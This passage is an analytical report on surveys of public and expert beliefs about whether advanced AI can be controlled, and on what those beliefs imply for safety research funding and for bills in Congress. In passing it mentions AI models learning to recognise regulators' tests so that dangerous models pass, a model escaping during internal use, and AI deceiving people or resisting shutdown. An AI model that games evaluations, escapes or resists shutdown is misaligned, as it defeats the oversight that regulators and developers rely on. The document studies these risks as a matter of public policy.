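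The wording doesn't seem to have mattered much. GovAI randomly showed 2,000 Americans one of three versions of the statement, about AI, robots or both, and found no statistically significant difference between the responses. But agreement with any version is a limited measure of belief in control, because people can agree that AI needs careful management whether they think companies already manage it carefully or think nobody is capable of it.

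Worldwide polls are mostly about whether AI is good or bad on balance. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people in the surveyed countries who say that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, although anxiety also rose. Americans have moved the other way more recently. In the Bentley and Gallup poll, nearly four in ten said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. American fears are therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere think. The worldwide optimism also doesn't show that people believe AI can be controlled, since they can find a translation app useful without having any view on whether people will be able to control its successors.

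### A question that would measure belief in control today

A single well-designed question could replace much of this guesswork. It might read:

> Some AI systems may one day be far more capable than people. As far as you know, do scientists and engineers already have a reliable way to stop or correct such a system if it acted against people's wishes? Please answer about whether they have a way to do it, not about whether companies would use it.
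>
> - Yes, they already have one
> - No, they do not have one yet
> - Don't know

The word "already" separates what people think is known now from what they hope for, which the 2023 statement about humanity doesn't do. Naming scientists and engineers, and setting aside what companies would do, should reduce the effect of distrust. The question specifies very capable systems because someone could reasonably think that developers control today's chatbots well enough. It also describes control in everyday words, so people shouldn't have to guess whether it means control over a machine or over their own job. People would choose between yes and no instead of agreeing with a statement, which reduces the effect of some people's tendency to agree. Pollsters could show "no" first to half the sample in case people favour whichever answer they see first.

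The survey could easily test how much distrust of companies still matters by replacing "scientists and engineers" with "AI companies" for a random half of the respondents. If 30% said yes about scientists and 20% about companies, the 10-point difference would show how much the mention of companies lowers people's confidence. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

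Results also depend on the sample. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared a nationally representative sample with one from Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants. The Prolific participants closely matched the census on age and sex but still gave substantially different answers about AI. Polls of people who choose to take part can be even less accurate. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that most participants disagreed with a statement much like the one from 2023, that humans will be able to maintain control over increasingly advanced AI systems. The participants were the outlet's own readers, so the result can't show that Americans in general have lost confidence since 2023.

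Many yes answers to the new question would support the false-assurance view, and many no answers would support the low-salience view. The most common answer might well be "don't know". About a quarter of Americans were unsure even whether they trusted an AI's creators, and most people have much less basis for judging what engineers can do. In that case, campaigners who explained that no reliable method exists would be giving many people new information rather than correcting a mistaken belief.

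## Where public and expert answers can be compared

No pollster seems to have asked the public and AI experts the same question about whether people can control advanced AI. Several have asked both groups the same questions about related subjects, such as regulation, jobs and the chance of a disaster. The public is far less hopeful than experts about the effects of AI, but the two groups are about equally likely to worry that the government will regulate AI too little. When both groups estimated the chance of one kind of serious harm, the public's estimate was much lower.

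### Pew's paired surveys

The largest comparison is *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The adults belong to a panel that Pew recruits through randomly chosen home addresses. To find the experts, Pew listed everyone who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, then kept only those living in the United States to make the two groups easier to compare.

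Pew Research Center emailed 7,933 experts, of whom about 13% responded. So few people answered the first invitations that Pew paused, rewrote the email and later began offering a $25 gift card. The conferences included NeurIPS, one of the main venues for machine-learning research, but also trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo and meetings on ethics and public policy. Pew's experts are therefore a broader group than AI researchers.

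| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
| Are highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
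| Are highly concerned about AI causing job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 24% | 76% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |

The first row is about everyday control, such as being able to refuse a facial scan at an airport, rather than the ability to stop a misbehaving AI system. The public and experts also agree less than the row suggests. In the chapter *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, McClain and colleagues report that 26% of the public weren't sure how much control they wanted, compared with 4% of experts. Among people with an opinion, 74% of the public wanted more control (55 ÷ 74), compared with 60% of experts (57 ÷ 95).

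The agreement on regulation is more informative, but it shows only whether people worry more about too much regulation or too little. A researcher who wants companies to publish their test results and a voter who wants to ban superintelligence could both fear that the government will do too little. According to *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, another chapter of the report, 21% of experts were unsure which way regulation was more likely to go wrong, compared with 16% of the public.

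Experts and the public differ most over AI's benefits. The experts' gender doesn't explain the gap. Most are men, who tend to be more optimistic about AI, but even among female experts, 36% expected a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men in the general public. Experts' optimism about benefits doesn't reliably indicate what they think about control, though. Many of Pew's experts seem to expect AI to be good for the country and still want more safety oversight.

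Pew's later surveys cover only the public. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62%, while distrust of companies remained at 59%. It also reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. By June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same as in 2024, according to SSRS, a research firm that runs surveys for Pew. Without a new survey of experts, nobody can tell whether the gap has changed. The Next Web (2026) still used the 2024 expert figures when it compared the two groups that June.

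### Rules for AI that can feel

A second matched survey shows a larger disagreement about regulation. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults the same questions about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and to feel things such as pleasure and pain. About 6% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The invitation didn't reveal the specific topic, so people with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to respond.

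Each person saw seven of 14 statements about risks and policy, so about 260 researchers and 380 members of the public rated each one. With groups of that size, a difference of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. Several differences were much larger:

- 85% of the public and 68% of researchers agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now.
- 66% of the public and 41% of researchers agreed that governments should pass regulation now.
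- 41% of the public and 17% of researchers agreed that developers should never build such systems.

Only 11% of the researchers agreed that governments should never regulate these systems, and 78% disagreed. About as many supported waiting until such systems exist or are close (38%) as supported regulating now, so much of their resistance to regulation seems to be about timing.

In one item, respondents considered whether an AI system with subjective experience should be free to act and "not be under the control of others". 51% of the public and 57% of researchers disagreed, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The item is about whether people should keep control, so someone could answer it without any view on whether they can. Respondents also estimated the chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience, which was the closest they came to a question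 about technical ability. The median estimate was 60% in both groups.

These results don't transfer easily to AI safety in general. The statement didn't specify who was at risk, so support for safeguards might come from concern for people or for a machine that can suffer. The public sample came from Prolific, whose participants can differ from other Americans in their attitudes to AI.

Pew found that the public and experts agreed on regulation, while Dreksler and colleagues had found a 25-point gap a few months earlier, perhaps because the surveys differed in their questions and their experts. Pew asked whether people worried more about too little regulation or too much, and someone who fears too little may still think it premature to write laws about machines that feel, the subject of the Dreksler question. Dreksler and colleagues recruited experts only from leading technical venues, whereas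 Pew also drew on conferences on ethics, law and government, where support for regulation is probably higher.

### Forecasts of harm

The public is sometimes less worried than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public from May and June 2026. All three groups estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

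Experts may be able to think of more ways for AI to cause a disaster. The causes that forecasters mentioned most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, neither of which requires people to lose control of an AI system. The size of the harm also matters. In 2022, superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction from AI than AI experts did, yet here they gave a higher chance of a smaller disaster.

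*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), by contrast, cites a study in which American voters considered society-wide risks from AI more likely and more serious than experts did, although both groups favoured regulation. Which group sees more risk seems to depend on which harms they are rating and who counts as an expert.

In a 2024 study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate short scenarios about the future of AI. The experts thought the scenarios more likely to happen than the public did, but less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight, relative to benefit, when judging whether a development was good overall, so an expert and a member of the public could agree on a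 development's risks and benefits and still disagree about whether to go ahead with it.

Some of the scenarios are closely related to alignment, including "AI acts according to moral concepts" and "AI considers humans as a threat". But each person rated only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. That is too few to say much about any single scenario, though the overall pattern is based on far more ratings.

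### What researchers believe about public concern

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Just over half (55%) said almost entirely (11%) or to a large extent (44%), while 29% said somewhat and 17% said not much or hardly at all. The first two answers made up 59% in 2022, so that share changed little after the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

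The question didn't specify which people or which concerns, so one respondent might have been thinking of a neighbour whose fears come from films about killer robots, and another of a colleague who signs open letters about extinction. Respondents who blamed misunderstandings also didn't necessarily believe that AI is safe. A researcher could think that most people worry about the wrong things and still fear that nobody will solve alignment in time.

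Pew's results only partly fit the view that misunderstanding is the main cause of public concern. If it were, people should worry most about things that don't trouble experts. But the public and experts were equally concerned about bias, and slightly more experts (70%) than members of the public (66%) were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI. Job losses are the most likely subject of public misunderstanding, but about three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. Some of the difference in worry about job losses may depend on whose jobs are at risk.

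Researchers can also be wrong about what the public thinks. Dreksler and colleagues asked some researchers and members of the public for the year by which an AI system with subjective experience would be as likely as not to exist, and then asked them to guess the median answer of one of the two groups. The median answer was 2050 in both groups, but each expected the other to give an earlier year. The median researcher guessed 2040 for the public, and the median member of the public guessed 2035 for researchers.

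### Why 27% and 35% cannot measure a gap

There is no matched question about control, so the public and expert figures come from separate surveys. In 2023, 27% of American adults trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. In Field's survey, 35% of experts agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The expert figure is 8 points higher, but because the questions differ, the gap does not show that experts are more confident than the public.

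One person could reasonably answer no to the first question and yes to the second. She might think that AI companies are too reckless to trust, but that the government could always cut the power to a data centre. If everyone in both groups held these views, the public would score 0% on the first question and experts would score 100% on the second.

Sampling error alone could account for the 8 points. With 1,099 adults and 111 experts, the margin of error for the difference is

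1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 1,099 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 111) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 points, even if both samples were random, which the experts certainly weren't.

The apparent gap also depends on which figures are compared. Leaving out the adults who weren't sure raises the public figure from 27% to about 36%, and the other 2023 question, on whether humanity will be able to control powerful AI, gives 57%. Leaving out the seven or so safety researchers in Field's survey raises the expert figure to about 37%, because their average was too low for any of them to have agreed with the off-switch statement.

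| Public figure | All experts (35%) | Experts other than safety researchers (37%) | Safety researchers (0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust creators to control all versions (27%) | Experts more confident by 8 points | Experts more confident by 10 | Public more confident by 27 |
| The same, leaving out the unsure (36%) | Public more confident by 1 | Experts more confident by 1 | Public more confident by 36 |
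| Humanity will control powerful AI (57%) | Public more confident by 22 | Public more confident by 20 | Public more confident by 57 |

A campaigner could cite real survey results from the bottom right cell to argue that the public has a false sense of security, while a technology company could cite those in the top middle cell to argue that the public is needlessly afraid.

To compare the public with experts, pollsters should ask both groups the same question in the same words at about the same time. Pew's two samples were large enough to detect a difference of about 4 points, so adding one such question in 2024 would have shown far more than any comparison of separate surveys can. Pollsters should still report safety researchers' answers separately, because a list of conference speakers contains few of them.

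### Knowledge, pictures of AI and trust

The simplest explanation for the differences is that experts know more. Americans know little about AI. In the summer of 2026, the Rutgers University survey tested 5,154 adults on whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. (If the survey offered a "don't know" option and counted it as wrong, people knew somewhat more than this score suggests.) People who use AI every day averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how it works.

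Daily users were about as worried as everyone else (48% compared with 50%), but their knowledge scores were also about the same, so these results don't show whether ignorance causes worry. A better test would compare the worries of high and low scorers and give the same 12 statements to experts.

Experience with AI does not seem to have reassured the public. Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, though the wording of the question changed slightly. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI barely moved. Earlier studies reviewed by Brauner and colleagues conflict: in one, people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI was riskier, while in others, people with more technical competence tended to trust it more. Learning more about AI may reassure people about some dangers and alert them to others.

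A second explanation is that the public pictures AI as an agent with a mind while experts picture a tool. Field found both pictures among experts, but nobody seems to have put his statements to the public. The closest matched evidence comes from Dreksler and colleagues, who asked which jobs an AI system would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled person. For a therapist, 68% of the public thought it would, compared with 43% of researchers. For a fair judge, the figures were 61% and 33%. The public was also more likely than researchers to think that systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous than those without it (59% against 46%). As AI takes on more of these jobs, the public might therefore start to believe that it has a mind and is dangerous, while researchers still see it as only a capable program.

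So far this difference hasn't led the public to expect conscious machines sooner than researchers do. Subjective experience is also a poor proxy for agency, because a system could pursue its own goals without feeling anything.

There is better evidence that trust in institutions matters. In Pew's survey, 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. That 21-point gap is much wider than the one between experts and the public, and a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to explain it. The two groups of experts had similar confidence in the government, so those in business were not simply more trusting in general. They may know more about how careful companies are, or be reluctant to think badly of their employers. The choice of experts again affects the comparison with the public,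 since university experts distrusted companies about as much as the public did (59%).

Politics affects trust too. Between 2024 and early 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The Rutgers surveys found a similar reversal in confidence that AI itself will act in the public interest, which fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. What people in each party know about AI can't have changed enough in two years to explain these shifts.

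Distrust of companies can't explain why the public and Pew's experts differ so widely on AI's benefits. The two groups distrusted companies almost equally, yet the experts were more than three times as likely to expect AI to be good for the country.

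## How beliefs about solvability bear on research funding and regulation

AI policy should depend heavily on whether people can control advanced AI. If a reliable method exists, a law only has to make developers use it, whereas if none can ever exist, the law has to stop them from building the system. Large majorities of Americans support safety rules for AI, but there is little evidence that they base this support on how hard they think control is. Pollsters have also rarely asked about the other obvious remedy, public funding for safety research.

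### What each belief implies

A voter who thinks that losing control of superhuman AI would be a catastrophe may favor different policies depending on whether she thinks control is technically possible. If she believes a reliable method already exists, the remaining task is to make every developer use it, which inspections and fines could do. Delay would only postpone the benefits. If she believes researchers could find a method with enough effort, she has reason to support funding the research and allowing time for it. If she expects them to find one too late, the case for slowing AI development is stronger because they need more time. If she is sure that no method can exist, the only safe course is not to build the system, and research would be useful only to prove that control is impossible to people who disagree.

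Money and time can be worth more together than apart. Suppose researchers have the same chance, p, of finding a method in each year, and that systems dangerous enough to need it arrive in T years. The chance of finding it in time is

1 − (1 − p)^T

With a yearly chance of 5% and five years to go, the chance of solving the problem in time is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. Suppose that extra funding doubles the yearly chance and a law slowing AI development adds five years. The table gives the results for this case and for an easier problem, where the yearly chance starts at 20%.

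| Policy | Harder problem (5% a year) | Easier problem (20% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23% | 67% |
| More funding | 41% | 92% |
| Five more years | 40% | 89% |
| Both | 65% | 99% |

For the harder problem, money alone adds 18 points and delay alone adds 17. Together they add 42, which is 7 more than the sum, because money helps researchers make better use of each extra year. For the easier problem, they add 25 and 22 points separately but only 32 together, because either one nearly solves the problem on its own. Small increases in money and time reinforce each other if the chance of success starts below about 63% (1 − 1/e), and doublings like these do so if it starts below about 38%. People who think the problem is solvable but the present odds are poor therefore have the most reason to want both, while optimists could choose whichever is cheaper.

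The example leaves out at least three complications. First, delay helps only if researchers can use it. If they need more capable systems to experiment on, and their yearly chance of solving the harder problem drops to 1% during the delay, five extra years raise their overall chance from 23% to 26%. Second, safety research may make AI more capable and so bring the danger sooner. If the extra funding doubles the yearly chance but cuts the time available from five years to three, the overall chance is 27% instead of 41%. If it cuts the time to two years, the chance is 19%, lower than the 23% without extra funding.

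The third complication is that there may be no method to find. Someone who puts the chance that one exists at 50% should halve every figure in the table. She should also learn from failure. Suppose she thinks that researchers would have a 10% chance each year of finding a method if there is one, and ten years pass without success. Her belief that one exists should then fall to

(0.5 × 0.9^10) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5) ≈ 0.26

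She could start out wanting to fund research and end up wanting a permanent ban, without any change in her values.

### Voters choose the middle option

In June 2026 the pollsters behind AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters three choices, each between two approaches to regulation.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
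| Guardrails or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

The AI Policy Institute has an interest in these results because, according to its *New Polling* (2026), part of its work is to educate policymakers and the public about the "urgent need" for public action. It also drew its respondents from panels that people choose to join. But it published the full wording of its questions, and the wording matters a good deal.

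The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proves that they would be safe. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls this an "outright ban" in its charts, though its text explains that the ban is temporary. Under the guardrails option, developers would have to build in protections against extreme risks, including measures that stop AI "evading human control".

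That second option presupposes that such protections exist. If nobody knows how to make them for a more powerful system, no company could comply, and mandatory guardrails would amount to a ban. A voter who believed this would have little reason to prefer one option to the other. The 66% who chose guardrails presumably expected them to work and to be milder than a ban, but the poll has no question about that.

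Among the same voters, 82% also agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it, which sounds much like the ban. At least 48% (82 + 66 − 100) must therefore have agreed with this and also preferred guardrails to a ban. These answers are consistent if people expect companies to be able to demonstrate control, or if they noticed that the ban starts sooner, since it covers anything more powerful than today's AI.

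Some voters may instead have just agreed with whatever statement they were given. The institute gave them three statements about control, and agreeing was the cautious answer to all of them. One statement, with 84% agreement, combined the claim that losing control is a serious risk with the demand that Congress address it, so people who accepted only half of it had no good answer. The most popular statement, with 86% agreement, was that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. That shows that people want such a switch, but not that engineers can guarantee one, and the experts in Field's survey disagreed about whether they can.

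However, a tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain most of this support. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements, and more than eight in ten still backed human oversight of AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute's larger survey, from autumn 2025, comes closest to linking views on AI development to solvability. In it, 64% of American adults thought that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 34% who would wait and 30% who said never. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Only the 34% made their answer depend on control. Those who said never may think control is impossible, or may not want superhuman AI even if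 it is fully controllable.

For "expert-level" AI, roughly as good as skilled human professionals, 40% would wait and 17% said never. The share saying never nearly doubles as the AI becomes more capable. This could be because people think stronger systems are harder to control, or because they see less use for them.

The Future of Life Institute released the survey alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence. In the institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, its president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone as an opponent of a race except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, classes 16% of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous in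 its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

Respondents had also read that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits and extreme risks, and that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". People who had never considered that possibility may have become more cautious than they would have been in an ordinary conversation.

Respondents did not distinguish much between approaches. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported drug-style rules that require testing before release. Software-style regulation, under which companies can usually release a product first and fix it later, came third, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. So at least a third of respondents must have supported both drug-style and software-style regulation.

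### Polls without a campaigner behind them

Pollsters with no obvious stake in AI policy report similar views. In September 2026, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac University Poll that they supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. This result is more convincing than one from a plain question about safety because the question mentions a slowdown. But few people can know whether that slowdown would last a few weeks or ten years.

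Quinnipiac also offered four views on how fast American companies should develop AI. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until the systems' safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. That 30% is less than half the 64% who backed an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. One reason is that the institute asked people whether they supported or opposed a pause, while Quinnipiac gave them a milder alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for the ban also fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. In its *New Poll*, 80% chose mandatory safety standards from four approaches that ranged from pausing AI altogether to letting companies develop it freely.

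The public may prefer slowing AI development or setting standards to stopping it because people think AI can be controlled with effort. The results can be explained equally well by the general tendency to pick a middle option when unsure. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations because none measured whether respondents believed AI could be controlled.

Evaluating safety also differs from proving it, because testers can evaluate a system and find it dangerous, or find that they can't tell. Someone who wants a stop until safety "can be evaluated" might accept a good set of tests, whereas a stop until safety is proven could last forever.

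The Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago polled 2,140 adults later the same month. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China (Fortune, 2026, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*). People could rate every goal as very important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for control. Still, the ranking suggests that more people would choose control than innovation if they had to pick one.

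In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. The Project has reason to want fast progress, since it is concerned with America's technological lead over its rivals. Some of the 80% may have been thinking of data theft rather than rogue AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters would keep stricter rules even if China might then take the lead.

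People can support AI rules without having a firm opinion about the technology, and can reasonably want competent inspections without knowing how they would work. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports 89% support for independent review of AI systems before companies deploy them. But when Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or the developer, Anthropic, more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

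### Whether people reason from control to policy

The best available evidence is correlational, and it roughly fits the expectation that people who fear AI can't be controlled will want stricter rules. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. About 60% of those who thought the European Union's planned AI rules weren't strict enough strongly feared that AI would become uncontrollable, compared with about 29% of those who thought the rules appropriate. The fear may have led people to want stricter rules, or seeing the rules as weak may have made them more afraid. A general dislike of AI could also explain both answers.

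In the United States, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who trusted AI companies or AI technology more were less supportive of slowing or banning advanced AI. Its measure of trust in companies includes a question about whether an AI's creators can control all its versions, so the finding is consistent with confidence in control reducing support for limits. But the measure also includes general trust, and people who trust an industry tend to oppose regulating it whether or not its products are dangerous.

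*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in seven countries, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for AI regulation. It also found no effect of trust in government, whereas the American study found that people who trusted the government more were more supportive of restrictions. The studies measured different outcomes, since the seven-country study covered whether people think AI requires regulation at all, and they can think so without wanting to slow it down. Both studies found that people who see AI as riskier want more regulation. Most people may form a view on regulation by judging how dangerous AI is, without asking whether it can be made safe.

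What people know about AI's failures could also affect the policies they want. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and divided them into three groups by score. In the highest-scoring group, 72% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until there is proof it can be controlled, or should never be developed, compared with 49% in the lowest. The highest scorers were also more likely to call the danger of AI "becoming impossible to control" a good reason not to develop it (77% against 52%).

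The test is partly circular. Its correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a worried person who guessed would tend to get these right. Low scorers also gave less weight to almost everything, including the benefits. For example, 68% of them thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. They may have been less interested in the subject rather than more confident about control.

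### The missing polls on research money

There seems to be no published poll on whether governments should spend more on AI safety research, or one that makes people choose between such spending and regulation. This is a serious gap because a majority of AI researchers say that safety research deserves higher priority, and the view this comes closest to endorsing is that such research is worthwhile.

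University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 46.5% of American adults supported federal funding for AI research. The survey question is the closest to one about funding safety research, but it covers AI research of every kind. Someone who fears AI might favour research that makes models safer but oppose the funding because it could also make them more powerful.

In January 2025, AI Policy Institute (2025) found that 56% of voters wanted Congress to authorise the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, while 12% were opposed and 32% weren't sure. In June 2026, 64% wanted Congress to authorise the agency, which had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Support rose from 48% to 66% among Republicans but barely changed among Democrats (63% and 67%). The question's wording had also changed, and part of the rise may reflect the change of president,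 like the shifts in trust that Pew found. Neither question mentioned a budget, and fewer voters may support paying for the agency than authorising it.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports that 72% of local officials supported rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The other policies in its summary range from job retraining to subsidies for making computer chips, but don't include funding for safety research.

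A useful poll would first ask people whether scientists already have a reliable method of controlling AI, then let them divide a fixed sum between research on control, inspectors to enforce safety rules and something unrelated, such as hospitals. The answers would show whether people who say there is no such method want to spend more on finding one.

### What climate experiments suggest

Climate researchers have tested whether people who dislike a remedy are more likely to deny the problem. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told participants that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, and paired the claim with different policies. When the policy was government regulation, 22% of Republicans thought the temperature would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market and green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers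 were about the same either way.

The effect isn't limited to conservatives. In another of their experiments, people who favoured gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen after reading that the solution was looser gun laws.

In *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015) tested a similar idea on about 3,000 people in the United States and England. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, such as by reflecting sunlight back into space. People who first read about its possible contribution to addressing climate change disagreed less along cultural lines about whether a climate study was valid. Campbell and Kay had asked people about a forecast, whereas this experiment asked them to judge a scientific study, but the result supports the general claim that the remedies people hear about affect how they judge the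 evidence.

The other possible distortion is that hope of a technical fix makes people less willing to accept limits, but results on this conflict. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (2017), Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues gave 984 American adults information about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Some of these descriptions made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for cutting emissions. Reading about reforestation had no such indirect effect. By contrast, Kahan and colleagues found that people who read about geoengineering became slightly more concerned about climate change.

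Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) studied behaviour instead of opinions in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. Germans who learned about aerosol injection, a form of geoengineering, bought more carbon offsets than those who didn't. Perhaps they concluded that the situation must be desperate if scientists were considering it.

If AI works the same way, a campaign that pairs the claim that nobody knows how to control AI with a proposed ban might lead AI enthusiasts to reject the claim because they dislike the ban. Pairing the claim with research funding might avoid that. News of progress on alignment could weaken support for limits on AI, or it could show people that the danger is real enough for companies to work on it.

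The comparison with climate change is limited in two ways. First, American views on climate change were already firmly partisan when these researchers ran their experiments, whereas Democrats and Republicans in AIPI's poll differed by only five points on the off switch and one point on waiting for proof of control. Weaker partisan hostility to the remedy may cause less denial. Second, the technical fixes differ. Removing carbon dioxide can partly replace cutting emissions, so it is sometimes sensible to want fewer cuts after hearing about removal. In the harder case of the toy example, research and delay make each other more valuable, so hope of a solution would be a reason to want more time. No one has tested whether the public would see it that way.

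### What the bills assume

As of early December 2026, three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

Requiring approval before release assumes that somebody can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 models submitted are dangerous, and that the tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 10% of the safe ones. The regulator would approve 855 safe models and 10 dangerous ones. The share of dangerous models would fall from 5% to 1.2%, a real gain but hardly proof of safety. If models learn to recognise the tests and only 20% of the dangerous ones fail,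 the regulator would approve 40 dangerous models, or 4.5% of those approved. The law would then reassure people but barely reduce the share of dangerous models.

The regulator could instead refuse any model it can't confidently judge, but without reliable tests, the law would become a ban, as with AIPI's guardrails. A rule about release also does nothing about a dangerous model that escapes while its developer is still using it internally.

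The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would rely less on a final test, because government evaluators placed inside AI companies could see problems before release. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which makes most sense to people who think a solution is possible but may come too late. Developers would be liable for harm that their models do to third parties through unintended actions. Companies would still judge for themselves whether they can control a model, but they would have a financial reason to judge carefully. This incentive depends on the harm being small enough for a company to pay for and on courts still being able to order payment.

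Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This avoids requiring something nobody knows how to do, but it leaves unclear how safe a model has to be.

These distinctions don't seem to trouble voters. In AIPI's June poll, 71% supported a bill requiring tests "to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors", although tests can find ways to weaponize a system without ruling out others. Almost as many (69%) supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report safety risks to the government. That bill doesn't depend on whether anyone can control AI, and it would be useful to regulators whether they approve models, slow their development or have banned them.

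## Whether saying that the problem is hard raises or lowers support

Campaigners for laws like these have to decide how much to tell voters about what researchers can't yet control. Saying that no reliable method of controlling advanced AI exists, or that one will be hard to find, might make people demand action, but it might also make them give up or stop listening. No published experiment seems to have tested such a message by itself. In the most similar experiments, warnings about AI usually raised concern, and they generally raised support for regulation when researchers measured it.

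### Why support might rise or fall

If the false-assurance view is right, saying that the problem is hard should raise support for limits on AI, because voters who learn that engineers don't have the problem under control have a reason to want limits.

Her support could fall for two reasons. She might believe the message and lose hope, because a letter to her senator may seem pointless if the best-paid engineers in the world can't control these systems. Or she might not believe it, because it sounds like a film plot. Someone who has lost hope needs to hear about an action that would work, while a sceptic needs better evidence of the danger.

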